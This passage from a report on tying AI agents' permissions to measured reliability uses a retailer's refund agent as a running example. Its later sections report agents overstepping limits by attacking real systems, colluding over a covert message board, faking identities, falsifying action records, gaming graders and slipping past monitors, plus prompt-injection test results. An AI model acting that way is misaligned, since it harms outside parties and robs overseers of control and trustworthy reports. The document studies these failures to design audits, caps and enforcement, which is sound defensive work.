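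The number of incidents is a poor test of reliability unless it is compared with the number of uses. If a wrong refund counts as a minor incident, the retailer's agent would lose a level for three mistakes in 4,000 refunds, a far better record than the retailer requires, while an agent that spoiled two merges out of ten would keep its level.

The retailer could use a rate instead. Nobody checks every refund once the agent acts alone, so suppose a clerk checks one in ten, and the retailer lowers the permission if three of the last 100 checked refunds were wrong. An agent that fails at the tolerable rate of 0.5% would trigger this rule in about 1.4% of samples of 100. If its failure rate rose to 5%, it would trigger the rule after about 60 checks on average. By then it would have issued about 600 refunds, 30 of them wrong, at a cost of up to 1,500 dollars.

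AWS and shyanming both want demotion to be fast and promotion slow. That suits refunds because if the retailer demotes a good agent by mistake, it pays a clerk 25 cents a refund while someone investigates, whereas each mistake by a bad agent left in place can cost 50 dollars. The balance is different where people can't take over the work. An agent that blocks attacks on a network may do more harm by stopping than by making occasional mistakes.

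Fast demotion also lets outsiders interfere with an agent's permissions. AWS's scheme demotes an agent as soon as its software detects an injection, and one of its checks looks for known attack phrases. If the retailer's agent copies customers' comments into the "reason" field of a refund, a customer could get it demoted by typing one of those phrases. Blocking that call would be enough, and the detection should count against the agent's record only if the agent followed the planted instruction.

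The retailer may not know at first what caused a failure, but it can immediately lower the affected action class by one level, as shyanming proposes, and suspend every class if it suspects deception or a stolen credential. It can also restore the last version of the agent that passed its tests, as AWS suggests. If an update caused the failure, lowering permissions alone would leave the faulty version running.

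Under Cloudflare's *The Agent Access Model*, an agent that loses access during a task can regain it only in a newly authorised task, so it can't recover the access by persuasion midway. Logged activity can justify wider access, but once someone approves the change, it applies only to future tasks.

Demotion must also reach every system that grants access. Microsoft's *ATF Conformance Assessment* (2026) compares the company's toolkit for governing agents with the Alliance's framework. The toolkit can lower an agent's privileges in several places, but Microsoft acknowledges that no single controller coordinates these reductions. An agent might lose a trust tier in one part of the software but keep that tier's access in another.

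### When good evidence stops applying

Incident rules respond only after something has gone wrong. Shajari's scheme, assurance-conditioned continuous authorization, can lower an agent's authority before the agent makes a mistake.

1. The system examines each piece of evidence and keeps it only if it is both valid and applicable to present conditions:

   usable evidence = { *e* : Valid(*e*, *t*) and Applicable(*e*, *X*) },

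   where *t* is the time and *X* is the current state of the agent and its surroundings.
2. It works out which claims the usable evidence supports, such as "this model trades reliably".
3. The owner's policy turns those claims into authority, including which actions the agent may take, up to what value and with whose approval.
4. The authority can never exceed a ceiling that the owner has fixed.
5. If the authority has changed, the system gives it a new version number, which Shajari calls an epoch.

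The retailer's record of 4,000 small refunds can remain valid but stop applying. Suppose a manufacturer recalls a kettle, and hundreds of customers claim refunds under terms the agent has never handled. The record is still accurate, but it covers only ordinary returns, so the retailer can send the recall claims to a clerk before the agent gets any wrong. Under a rule that only counted failures, the agent would keep working alone until mistakes accumulated. When the recall ends, the record applies again, and the agent can resume without another trial.

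The version numbers are used to handle actions already in progress, such as the queued trade described earlier. Suppose the system authorised the trade under epoch 41, and a cut in the agent's limit has since moved the epoch to 42. The enforcement point rejects the trade, which can go ahead only if it passes a complete new check under the smaller limit.

An approval can also lapse while the agent's authority stays the same. In another of Shajari's examples, an agent may place orders of up to 10,000 dollars, and an 8,000 dollar order receives the compliance clearance it needs, but someone then withdraws the clearance. Because the agent's limit hasn't changed, the epoch stays the same, and the queued order would pass the epoch check. Shajari proposes a second version number for such cases, but the prototype doesn't include it.

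In Shajari's tests, all in one simulated trading domain, the enforcement point rejected out-of-date orders. A real broker would need a way to check the number and place the order in one indivisible step, which Shajari did not test. Otherwise, the authority could change between the check and the order.

The scheme also depends on someone recording what each piece of evidence assumes. If nobody at the retailer writes down that the refund record assumes ordinary returns, the recall won't change the agent's permissions. Shajari acknowledges that finding missing assumptions and detecting unknown changes are still research problems. The retailer can at least record the conditions of its trial, including the products, the time of year, the kinds of claim and the state of the payment system.

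### What to retest after a change

*Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) proposes that every grant should list in advance which changes to the agent leave the grant in force. The paper calls this list the transition envelope. Any other change would suspend the grant before the agent's next consequential action, even if that action is well within the grant's limits.

The grant also fixes a ceiling *B*, the set of effects the agent may ever have under it. If the system proposes authority *P*, the agent receives only

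*P* ∩ *B*,

the part of *P* that lies within the ceiling. The system can reduce authority freely but needs evidence to expand it, and only a new grant from the user can change *B*.

Zhang and Zhang object to ladders on which a good record can raise the limit itself, including the Alliance's, because the agent often helps to produce the record. A coding agent that writes its own tests, for example, may write tests that its faulty code passes. Such evidence can reasonably decide how much of *B* to use, but *B* is then the only real limit on the damage. An outside audit or a person's signature can justify a tighter guarantee. Zhang and Zhang prove that an agent can't exceed the ceiling if the enforcement point sees every consequential action and correctly judges its possible effects. They have not measured how often real agents change in ways that matter, or how often their rules would suspend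 a harmless update.

Zhang and Zhang list six kinds of change that can make a grant out of date. The first six rows below follow their list, and the last covers the outside conditions that concern Shajari. The right-hand column lists steps the retailer might take.

| What changes | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Model, prompt or memory | The vendor replaces the model | Retest every action class |
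| Tools or credentials | The payment tool gains a "refund all" option | Retest refunds fully and other actions briefly |
| Delegation | The agent passes refunds to a sub-agent | Test the sub-agent as a new agent |
| Stage of the task | A repair moves from a test copy to the live site | Require a separate permission for the live site |
| Material the agent relies on | The agent starts saving customers' messages as instructions | Suspend this and test it with planted instructions |
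| Controls | Someone loosens the sandbox | Suspend every permission that relied on it |
| Outside conditions | A manufacturer recalls a product | Send the affected cases to a clerk |

A change in the stage of a task is easy to miss because the agent itself can stay the same. Software that checks only for new models and tools would not detect that a coding agent had moved from testing a repair to publishing it.

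The hardest decision is how much to retest when the model changes. A complete reset, the rule RuleMesh reports, is practical for small refunds, where the retailer needs 598 clean uses. For refunds of up to 500 dollars it needs 5,990 clean uses, and its second trial produced 900 for refunds between 50 and 500 dollars. At that rate the agent would need about seven trials to earn the permission, and it never will if the vendor always replaces the model sooner than that.

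Keeping the whole record would be worse, since a new model may fail in new ways. AWS's compromise is to run a set of prepared cases after every change to the agent's prompt, configuration or tool definitions. These include attempts to plant instructions and steal data, and a single unauthorised tool call blocks the release. This is a good way to catch serious faults, but a few dozen cases are too few to show that the agent still gets fewer than one refund in 200 wrong.

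The retailer can learn more by replaying its 4,000 past refunds through the new model without paying any of them. The retailer already knows the right answer for nearly all of them, so a clerk only needs to read the cases where the new model disagrees. If there are 60, the review costs 15 dollars. The replay won't include new products or new kinds of fraud, so some supervised use should follow.

A Bayesian record can also give old evidence partial weight. Suppose the retailer counts each refund by the old model as a tenth of a refund by the new one. The 4,000 refunds with three mistakes then count as 400 with 0.3 mistakes, and the new model needs about 310 refunds without a mistake to meet the 0.5% limit, roughly half the usual number. The weight of a tenth is a judgement, and the retailer should set it to zero if the replay goes badly. The retailer could reasonably choose a higher weight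 after a small change to the prompt than after a switch to a different company's model.

### A working system that still asks

PegasusAI Studio, the scientific computing system mentioned earlier, is at the start of this process. *Pegasus AI Studio* (Thareja, Rynge and colleagues, 2026) describes three levels of autonomy. At "assist", the agent only answers questions and proposes changes. At "approve", the default, it makes changes itself but asks before the riskier ones. At "autopilot", it makes all changes without asking.

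The default permissions already vary by action. The agent can read logs and edit files in the user's own project folders without asking. It must ask before writing anywhere else in the user's home folder, because a change to a settings file there could loosen its own permissions. It also needs approval each time it submits a workflow to the shared computers.

Thareja and colleagues have not moved any class of action to autopilot. They first want evidence that the agent can perform the action reliably without human correction, and they name resubmitting a workflow after a repair as a possible candidate. In one such case, a workflow to reconstruct the Event Horizon Telescope's images of a black hole failed twice. The agent found that three of the workflow's four software packages were missing, rebuilt them with the user's approval and resubmitted the workflow, which then completed all 55 jobs.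 This took less than an hour.

To collect more such cases, Studio records every failed run, including whether the user asked the agent for help, whether the user ran the workflow again and how that run ended. It then asks the user whether the agent's suggestion fixed the problem. Thareja and colleagues had not yet collected any answers to evaluate. Most users so far have been Studio's developers and collaborators who already know the underlying software.

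These records will be better evidence of whether a repair worked than of whether the agent could have made it alone. If a user corrects a bad repair and then resubmits the workflow successfully, the run looks like a success for the agent. Before letting the agent resubmit unattended, Studio's developers would need to count the repairs that users rejected or changed.

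## Whether tested reliability holds in real use

If Studio's developers counted every repair that users rejected or changed, they would know how well the agent repairs workflows while a user is watching. Premise 4 is that such a record also predicts what an agent will do after it gets the permission. Even if nobody changes the agent, a sound trial can fail to predict this because the cases change, an attacker turns up, permitted actions combine, or the agent treated the trial differently from real work.

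### When unusual cases become common

Suppose the retailer's agent handles 1,000 refunds in a trial. Of these, 950 are for ordinary returns, and the agent gets 2 of them wrong. The other 50 are unusual, such as refunds for orders that arrived in several parcels, and it gets 8 of those wrong. Its overall failure rate is 10 in 1,000, or 1%.

After granting the permission, the retailer opens a second warehouse. More orders now arrive in several parcels, and unusual cases rise from 5% of refunds to 30%. The agent handles each kind of case exactly as well as before, but its overall failure rate is now

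70% × 2/950 + 30% × 8/50 = 0.15% + 4.8%, or about 5%.

If the retailer has recorded the kind of each case, it can do this calculation as soon as the mix changes, before many refunds go wrong. This is a good reason to keep the record even where the permission doesn't depend on it. But 8 mistakes in 50 are consistent with a true rate from 7% to 29%, so the new overall rate could be from about 2% to 9%. The calculation also can't cover a kind of case that never came up in the trial.

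Impossible tasks are one such kind, and can bring out behaviour that an agent doesn't otherwise show. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces much of the incident to a test called ExploitGym, in which an agent must exploit a software flaw to retrieve a secret string. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some of those may have no solution. These 198 tasks, 22% of the total, made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on an unauthorised message board during the incident. The agents rarely gave up, and some of their methods became riskier the longer they worked.

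A trial containing only solvable tasks would give little warning of this. The retailer should include some refunds the agent has no permitted way to complete, such as one to a closed card, and check that it stops and reports the problem. Anthropic has added a similar case to its pre-release tests, a hacking exercise with no solution inside the permitted scope.

### When someone is attacking

A refund agent's failure rate also depends on who sends it requests. If a certain note in the comments box wins an undeserved refund half the time, and one customer in 10,000 uses it, the trick adds 0.005 percentage points to the failure rate. If the trick spreads to one customer in ten, it adds 5 percentage points.

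Anthropic commissioned a company called Trajectory Labs to test how well coding agents resist prompt injection. In July 2026, the company ran 72 scenarios ten times each. A successful attack would have done irreversible harm in real use, such as leaking private data or committing fraud.

| Model | Setting | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 | Automatic approval | 0% |
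| Anthropic's latest models | Permission checks off | 0.09% on average |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Codex's automatic approval | 5.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Codex with full access | 19.03% |

Automatic approval cut successful attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol by more than two-thirds. It made little difference for the Claude models, because they resisted nearly every attack without it. On this test, the choice of model mattered more than the approval setting, which favours judging the model as a whole. The test covered one version of each product, and OpenAI has since updated Codex's approval system. The test also used a browser connection that Trajectory Labs built, which lacked the safeguards in either company's own connection.

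No successful attacks in 720 attempts would normally rule out a success rate above 0.4%. But the ten attempts at each scenario are much alike, and counting each scenario only once raises that limit to 4.1%. Even the higher figure assumes that future attacks will resemble the 72 in the test, whereas a real attacker can write new ones and repeat any that works. Trajectory Labs had also optimised its attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, which is not among the models in the results. The test therefore shows how well those attacks transfer to newer models, but someone attacking Opus 5 would tailor attacks to it.

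Defences can partly generalise to new attacks. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked Claude Code's approval classifier, and Anthropic strengthened it against the attacks that Apollo disclosed. Apollo then tried a second set that Anthropic had no access to. In this set, the strengthened classifier caught about half of the attacks it would previously have missed, and missed about 2% of those it would previously have caught. Apollo designed both sets, though, so another attacker's methods might differ more.

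Limits that don't depend on the agent's judgement will protect the retailer more. The token for order 512, for example, works equally well against tricks nobody has thought of yet.

### Safe steps that do harm together

Suppose the retailer's agent can change a customer's email address, send a password reset link to the address on file, and issue store credit. It may have a clean record on each action, but if it does all three in that order for a stranger, the stranger gets control of the customer's account and the credit added to it.

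*From Admission to Invariants* (2026) proves that for any rule that applies to a whole sequence of actions, some sequence can break the rule and still pass every check on single actions. The proof starts with a sequence that breaks the rule, for example by delegating work too many times. It then replaces every step that would raise an alarm with one that wouldn't, and the new sequence still breaks the rule. This result follows almost directly from the assumptions, and it doesn't show how often agents produce such sequences.

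*Securing Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an agent that allocates capacity on a mobile phone network and gradually moves it away from the emergency services. Every move passes its own check, but together they make the network miss a mandatory deadline for restoring the service. An attacker can also build such sequences on purpose. *STAC* (2025) studies attacks that chain together tool calls that look innocent one at a time.

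An operator can't feasibly test every sequence of actions. Taneja and Weber's twenty classes of action that can eventually run unattended allow 20³ = 8,000 sequences of three actions. Testing each sequence with 59 clean uses, the minimum for a 5% limit, would take 472,000 trials.

Shi, Du and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of agent security, prove the more general result that no program can determine, for every possible agent, whether that agent will ever try to exceed a fixed set of permissions. Such a program could also determine whether any given computation will ever finish, which is known to be impossible. This rules out perfect prediction, but an operator can still gather statistical evidence. An enforcement point can also block a forbidden call when the agent makes it, without predicting anything.

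Combinations of permissions are harder to foresee with several agents, because no single agent needs to hold all the permissions involved. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) offers a way to find risky arrangements before the agents run. In one example, an agent requests the release of a restricted resource and writes the evidence for its own request. A second agent reads that evidence and decides whether to grant the request. Each agent has only the access its job requires, but the first can influence the decision about its own access.

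To find such cases, Parisel places every resource in a tree that follows the company's structure, and defines the distance between two actions on different resources as

*d* = *F* / 2^(2*D* + 1),

where *D* is the depth of the smallest unit that contains both resources, and *F* runs from 1 to 2 with their sensitivity. In the example, finance and engineering both belong to operations, at depth 1. With *F* at 1.75, an action in finance and one in engineering are 1.75/8 = 0.22 apart. Two actions within the same finance team, at depth 3, are only 1.75/128 = 0.014 apart.

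Two agents can influence each other if they can communicate directly. One agent can also influence another by writing to something the other reads. In that case, Parisel finds the greatest distance between anything the first can write and anything the second can read. If that distance reaches a threshold the company has chosen, the software draws an arrow from the first agent to the second. It then checks the arrows for dangerous patterns, such as an agent that can influence whoever approves its access.

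Parisel presents a theory with a worked example but reports no experiment. The distance measures how far apart two resources are in the company, so the distance between reading a customer table and deleting it is zero. The method also treats an agent as if it held every permission of every agent it can influence, so it would probably flag many harmless arrangements. Its output would still be useful as a list of combinations for a person to review.

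The Hugging Face incident shows that agents can communicate if one can write to something another reads. OpenAI had intended the agents to work in isolation, but let them install software from a shared package store. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, describes in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) how the agents turned the store into a message board by creating folders whose names contained messages. METR notes that they needed only the minimal permissions for installing packages. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

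The agents also changed one another's behaviour. OpenAI describes one agent that recognised it had no authority to run code on Hugging Face's systems and paused, until another agent wrote "GO" on the board and set a six-minute deadline. Some agents took risks with their own tasks to gather information for the group. Testing each agent alone, however many times, could not have measured these effects.

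An operator can respond by testing whole tasks while all the agents that will share a system are running. It can also restrict combinations of actions. For example, the retailer could prohibit store credit for a day after an email address changes. The retailer wouldn't need to estimate the agent's reliability to set this rule, but someone would have to think of the combination first.

### Real systems that models took for a simulation

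Tests also differ from real use in ways that an agent may notice or misjudge. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during hacking exercises. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them.

In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the main public repository for Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to reach a security company's database. It repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence to the contrary. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name nearly matched that of its fictional target. An internal research model entered an outside system but stopped when it realised the system was real. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6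 accidentally made its task impossible, tried eight times to abandon it, and attacked outside systems when the command to stop didn't work.

Anthropic first took the models' statements at face value and described the incidents as closer to operational failures. It now attributes them to recklessness and to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence to justify carrying on. To find out what affected the models' decisions, its researchers altered the evidence and re-ran the models from points in the original records. The results for Opus 4.7 were as follows.

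| Change to the record | Runs in which Opus 4.7 acted against the real company |
|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| A registration record showing an established business | 67% |
| A banner saying that access is not permitted | 23% |
| A note from the operator prohibiting access | 0% |

Opus 4.7 had already recognised that the company was real, so more evidence of that made little difference. It had assumed that it was authorised, and it did less when told that it wasn't. After it saw the banner, most of its remaining actions were reads. An operator can therefore make an agent's behaviour more predictable by stating which systems it may touch. Mythos 5 was less responsive. It mentioned possible harm more often when there were signs that the internet was real, but it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

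The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar incident without any error in the network settings. It had deliberately given agents internet access to download tools, and had disabled some of the usual safeguards. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 unsanctioned actions across 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, in one of its 35 runs. The other five models took none in 44 runs. In the worst case, an agent created false identities to pressure the maintainer of a public software project into approving malicious code. The maintainer refused.

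None of these agents broke out of AISI's sandbox. Bhushan (2026), in *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue*, calls their behaviour an authority failure because they used their existing access for purposes nobody had approved. AISI had considered the risk of open internet access acceptable for earlier models and says it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models became more capable.

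Anthropic then built simulated versions of these situations. One is a hacking exercise whose only solution lies outside the permitted scope. Another gives the agent ordinary work in software, data or server management that it can't finish without testing or crossing the sandbox's boundary.

| Model | Severely harmful act in the hacking exercise | Attempted sandbox escape |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
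| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

The rank correlation between the two columns is exactly zero, so a model's rank in one does not predict its rank in the other. In a simplified version of the Hugging Face attack, all eight models scored 0%. A model's result in one situation can therefore be a poor guide even to a related one. However, eight models are a small sample, and Anthropic warns that the exact order depends on details of the automated tester.

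There are good reasons not to apply these percentages to a refund agent. The automated tester tries to provoke bad behaviour, so a fixed test would probably produce lower rates. Anthropic's first search, reported in July, found only three incidents in 141,006 evaluation runs. Anthropic expects such behaviour to be unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling the model to carry out an attack. Anthropic's auto-mode classifier would also have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, though only 7% of the research model's. But the sandbox results came from ordinary technical work, and a failure that is rare overall can be common under the right conditions, as it was for Mythos 5 at 82%.

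### Behaviour that depends on the grader

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use. But in Anthropic's simulated hacking exercise, models did severe harm only when they believed the situation was in some way fake. Suspecting a test can therefore make a model look more or less reliable than it would be in real use, so an operator can't correct for it by adding a fixed margin.

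Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, collect evidence that models attend to whoever is judging them. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, for example, wrote openly that one of the researchers' own experiments was a test, and wrote its code accordingly. Anthropic found internal patterns suggesting that Claude Opus 4.8 was aware of a grader in about 5% of a sample of training episodes in which neither the prompt nor the model mentioned one. Interfering with the equivalent patterns in Claude Fable 5 changed its behaviour and lowered its training score.

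This awareness becomes a serious problem if a model's goal is to satisfy its grader, which Højmark and colleagues call reward-seeking. The clerk in the retailer's trial rewards correct refunds, so an agent whose goal is correct refunds and one whose goal is the clerk's approval will do the same thing. Both will also pass the trials for deletions and merges, and longer trials won't distinguish them. They may act differently once the clerk stops checking, or when a wrong answer would look better to the clerk than the right one.

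To distinguish the two, the researchers changed what a model believed about its grader. They trained two copies of the model on thousands of invented documents. In one copy's documents, OpenAI's automated grader rewards finishing the task, while its leadership prefers honesty. The other copy's documents reverse these preferences. Each copy then had to choose between keeping an explicit promise and breaking it to complete a coding task. The measure is

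gap = (promises broken when the grader rewards completion) − (promises broken when it rewards honesty).

A model that ignored its grader and followed its developer would have a negative gap. For an early version of OpenAI's o3, the gap was 40% − 24% = 16 percentage points. For a later version from the same training run, it was 87% − 9% = 78 points. The later version would have appeared honest in about nine trials out of ten if it believed that its grader valued honesty.

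Training a model to cheat on tests also strengthened this tendency. In a different experiment on coding style, this training raised the average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 points for the openly available model gpt-oss-120b.

The versions of o3 had no safety training, so the results don't show that released models behave this way to the same extent. Højmark and colleagues also treat reward-seeking as specific to a kind of task. A model might think about graders when writing code, where training has often rewarded passing tests, and much less when talking to customers. Testing each action separately therefore still has some value. But correct refunds made while the clerk is watching can't show why the agent got them right, however many there are.

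### Audits, exposure, caps and pooling

The retailer can't rule out these failures in advance, but it can look for them after the grant and limit what they cost.

Random audits are the most direct remedy, because they measure the agent on real cases. They work best if the retailer chooses which refunds to check after the agent has paid them, so that the agent can't tell which ones a clerk will read. An agent that behaves well to please its grader then still has some reason to do so. It is unclear whether a model would respond to a one-in-ten chance of inspection as it does when inspection is certain.

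If a clerk checks a share *q* of all refunds, the chance of finding at least one of *m* wrong ones is

1 − (1 − *q*)^*m*.

A clerk who checks one refund in ten has a 90% chance of finding a fault that has caused 22 wrong refunds, but only a 10% chance of finding one that has caused a single wrong refund. Audits therefore suit small, repeated mistakes, but a database needs protection before an agent can delete it.

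The retailer should also check unusual cases more often. In the trial described above, 50 random checks would have found half a mistake on average, while checking all 50 unusual refunds would have found 8. The retailer still needs to check some ordinary refunds at random, in case the agent starts to fail there.

An auditor needs evidence from a source other than the agent. In the Hugging Face incident, METR found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the records it evaluated, by making it look as if they had run a different command. All the falsifications were small. A model's stated reasons can also mislead an automated monitor. When Anthropic ran one of its monitors on the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor flagged about 1% of actions with the model's reasoning included and about 50% with it removed. So the retailer's clerk should work from the payment system's log and the original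 order, and read the agent's explanation last.

Checking only that an agent completed its task can miss harm it caused, so some audits should cover everything the agent changed. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) tests coding agents for "harmful success", in which an agent does what the user asked but also causes unintended harm, such as deleting unrelated files. The user sees that the task is done and has no reason to look further. An agent might, for example, pay the right refund but also make the customer's record visible to all staff.

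Someone also has to act on what the auditors find. At OpenAI, an internal team noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May. The leaders who handled a related outage in July didn't know how significant those findings were. Testing resumed within days, and the attack on Hugging Face followed.

Increasing an agent's workload gradually limits how many mistakes it can make before the retailer has evidence from real use. The retailer could give the agent 200 real refunds in the first week, check every one, and assign more only if the results match those of the trial. If the agent's real failure rate were 5%, it would make about 10 mistakes that week, costing at most 500 dollars, compared with about 500 mistakes if it had started with 10,000 refunds.

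METR (2026) counted experience in real use as evidence when it reviewed Anthropic's assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 in March. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low, and said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. But the absence of known incidents is weaker evidence if nobody has looked thoroughly. An early version of Opus 4.6 had attacked outside systems in a test that January, and Anthropic discovered this only in August. The test was separate from the public release, so METR's statement was accurate, but the delay shows that a serious failure can go unnoticed for months.

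Gradual exposure is also weaker against opponents who can wait. A fraudster who finds a trick while the limit is 50 dollars may save it until the limit is 500. An agent may also pass the early stages because it is being closely checked, so the retailer should keep some audits at the last stage.

A spending cap limits the loss whatever its cause, and it doesn't depend on predicting what the agent will do. If the retailer caps small refunds at 4,000 dollars a day in total, a fault that lasts from Friday to Sunday can cost at most 12,000 dollars, including legitimate refunds. The cap has to cover all the agents that can pay refunds. An attacker who uses up the day's allowance can still leave genuine customers waiting until the next day. Money is the easiest thing to cap, but the agent that invented identities in AISI's test spent almost nothing. A limit on messages to outsiders would have constrained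 it more than a spending cap.

Pooling evidence from similar actions can help when an action is too rare to have its own record, but a pooled rate can hide one bad class, as the 1% for all refunds hid the unusual ones. Actions may be less similar than they look, as Anthropic's two simulated scenarios were. Before pooling two classes, the retailer should check whether versions of the agent that did well in one also did well in the other. If it has too little data to check, it should give the evidence from the other class little weight.

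Evidence that an agent is dishonest in one class of action should count for more in other classes than evidence that it is skilled. A variant of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had trained to cheat on its training tasks carried out the simulated attack on Hugging Face in 38% of runs, while none of the eight production models did so in any run.

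## How organisations enforce and account for agent permissions

A daily cap of 4,000 dollars on small refunds protects the retailer only if software refuses any refund that would exceed it. The rest of premise 5 is therefore practical. Companies have to run that software, keep its rules correct and be able to trace each action back to whoever allowed it.

### One refund, from request to log

Suppose a customer returns the lamp from order 512. In a company that follows current advice, the 40 dollar refund takes this route.

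1. The agent runs under its own identity, an account in the company's directory that no person or other agent shares.
2. The customer signs in, and the agent's session carries a token identifying the customer it is acting for.
3. The model writes refund(order 512, 40 dollars), and the software around it sends the call to a gateway, which is the enforcement point.
4. The gateway asks a policy engine for a decision. The engine compares the call and both identities with the company's rules and returns "allow" or "deny".
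5. If the answer is "allow", the gateway forwards the call to the payment service. That service makes its own checks, for example that order 512 belongs to this customer and that nobody has already refunded it.
6. The gateway and the payment service each write an entry in a log that the agent can't edit.

Microsoft recommends giving each agent identity a named owner and a written purpose. It also recommends that every service check the caller's rights again, as in step 5, because a service that trusts the earlier checks becomes the weakest point in the system. Its list of log fields includes the agent's identity and role, the action, the resource, the user and a number that links entries from different systems. The retailer should also log the evaluation record that justified the permission, so that if the trial later proves flawed, the retailer can find every refund that relied on it.

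Many users give the agent their own password instead of a separate identity. *Back to the Future*, a post from the US standards institute NIST, warns that this leaves nobody accountable, because it's impossible to tell from the log whether the person or the agent acted. The agent also gets all of the person's permissions.

The policy check has to happen on every call. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with the cyber agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, describes a support system that relies on stored approvals. An attacker who takes over a scheduling component uses those approvals to reach account functions, then moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds.

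### Why the check sits outside the model

AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* argues that operators should treat the model as an untrusted actor. A planted instruction or its own mistake can lead the model to break a limit set in the agent's instructions, but a fixed rule in the software that carries out the agent's tool calls works however the model reached its decision.

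The retailer could instead write the limit into each tool's code. AWS considers this more robust than instructions but hard to audit once the rules are spread across many tools. AWS's gateway keeps the rules in one place and blocks every call that no rule permits. When an agent requests its list of tools, the gateway omits those that the rules would always deny.

This protection covers only calls that go through the gateway. An agent with a shell and a stray token, as PocketOS's agent had, could bypass it. The rules also rely on some facts that the model supplies. The model can't alter the customer's identity in the token, but it fills in the order number and the amount. If it enters the wrong order number, the payment service will catch the mistake when that order belongs to another customer, but perhaps not when the same customer placed both orders.

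### What roles and attributes can express

Most companies already control what their staff can access in one of two ways. Role-based access control assigns permissions to roles, and each user gets the permissions of their role. Attribute-based access control decides each request by applying a rule to facts about the user, the action, the resource and the circumstances.

A role can show the result of an evaluation but not the evidence behind it. The retailer can put its agent in a "refund agent" role after a successful trial, but the role doesn't record how many refunds the trial covered. Unless someone sets an end date, the agent keeps the role until someone remembers to remove it. A role also doesn't distinguish between calls to the same tool with different arguments. To separate refunds by three sizes and three types of customer, the retailer would need nine roles, and probably nine versions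 of the refund tool.

Rules based on attributes handle both problems better. The following rule, in AWS's policy language Cedar, permits a refund only if it is under 50 dollars and the agent has an unexpired evaluation record.

```
permit (
  principal is AgentCore::OAuthUser,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"Refunds__pay",
  resource
)
when {
  principal.hasTag("refund_evaluation") &&
  principal.getTag("refund_evaluation") == "agent-v7-passed" &&
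  context.system.now < datetime("2027-03-01") &&
  context.input.amount_cents < 5000
};
```

The "principal" is the caller. The retailer's login system adds the tag "agent-v7-passed" to the agent's token once version 7 has passed its trial. A new version gets no tag until it passes its own trial. The third condition is the record's expiry date. From 1 March 2027 the rule permits nothing. AWS denies any call that no rule permits, so the retailer has to renew the record or send refunds back to a clerk.

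If the retailer loses confidence in the trial before March, it can add a rule that forbids these refunds. In Cedar, a matching "forbid" rule overrides every "permit" rule, so the retailer doesn't have to wait for the agent's current token to expire.

The retailer could add the trial's number of uses and failures to the rule, but no attribute can establish that the trial was done well. If a clerk approved refunds without reading them, the agent would still have the tag "agent-v7-passed".

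Some systems can update such facts automatically. The NIST concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) lists Next Generation Access Control, an attribute-based standard that can change a policy when a given event occurs. A retailer could use it to suspend refunds whenever the vendor replaces the model. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes rules that use data from an "information provider" during the check, such as a detector that scores a call for signs of an attack. The agent's failure rate in recent audits would also be useful, if the retailer can build a provider that supplies it.

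### What Microsoft and AWS recommend

| | Microsoft | AWS |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | One for each agent, with a named owner | Separate ones for the agent, the service it runs as, each transaction and the user |
| Tools | A curated set, with explicit allowlists for high-impact operations | None until a rule permits it |
| Limits on each operation | Separate roles for reading and writing, and approval for deletions, exports and changes to privileges | Rules on arguments, such as a refund's amount or an order's age |
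| Extra access | Ends when the workflow does | Credentials that last 15 to 60 minutes |
| Review | Regular, and after any material change to the workflow | Every quarter |

AWS and Microsoft agree on most points. Each of AWS's identities limits the agent in a different way. In the refund example, the service identity could rule out payroll records, the transaction could be limited to one refund, and the user identity restricts the agent to that customer's orders. AWS made its policy engine generally available in March 2026 (AWS, *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*, 2026). Microsoft puts more weight on the combined effect of permissions. An agent with modest access to email, files and a code repository may be able to do things that nobody would have approved as a whole.

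Neither Microsoft's nor AWS's security advice ties access to measured reliability. Microsoft bases access on what the task needs and how much harm a mistake could do. *AGENTSEC03-BP03 Implement least privilege with dynamic boundaries*, from AWS, recommends using activity logs to find which permissions an agent uses, and removing the rest. This is a good way to cut unneeded access, but it doesn't measure whether the agent uses its permissions correctly. An agent that deleted the wrong accounts every day might keep its permission to delete accounts, because the log would show frequent use.

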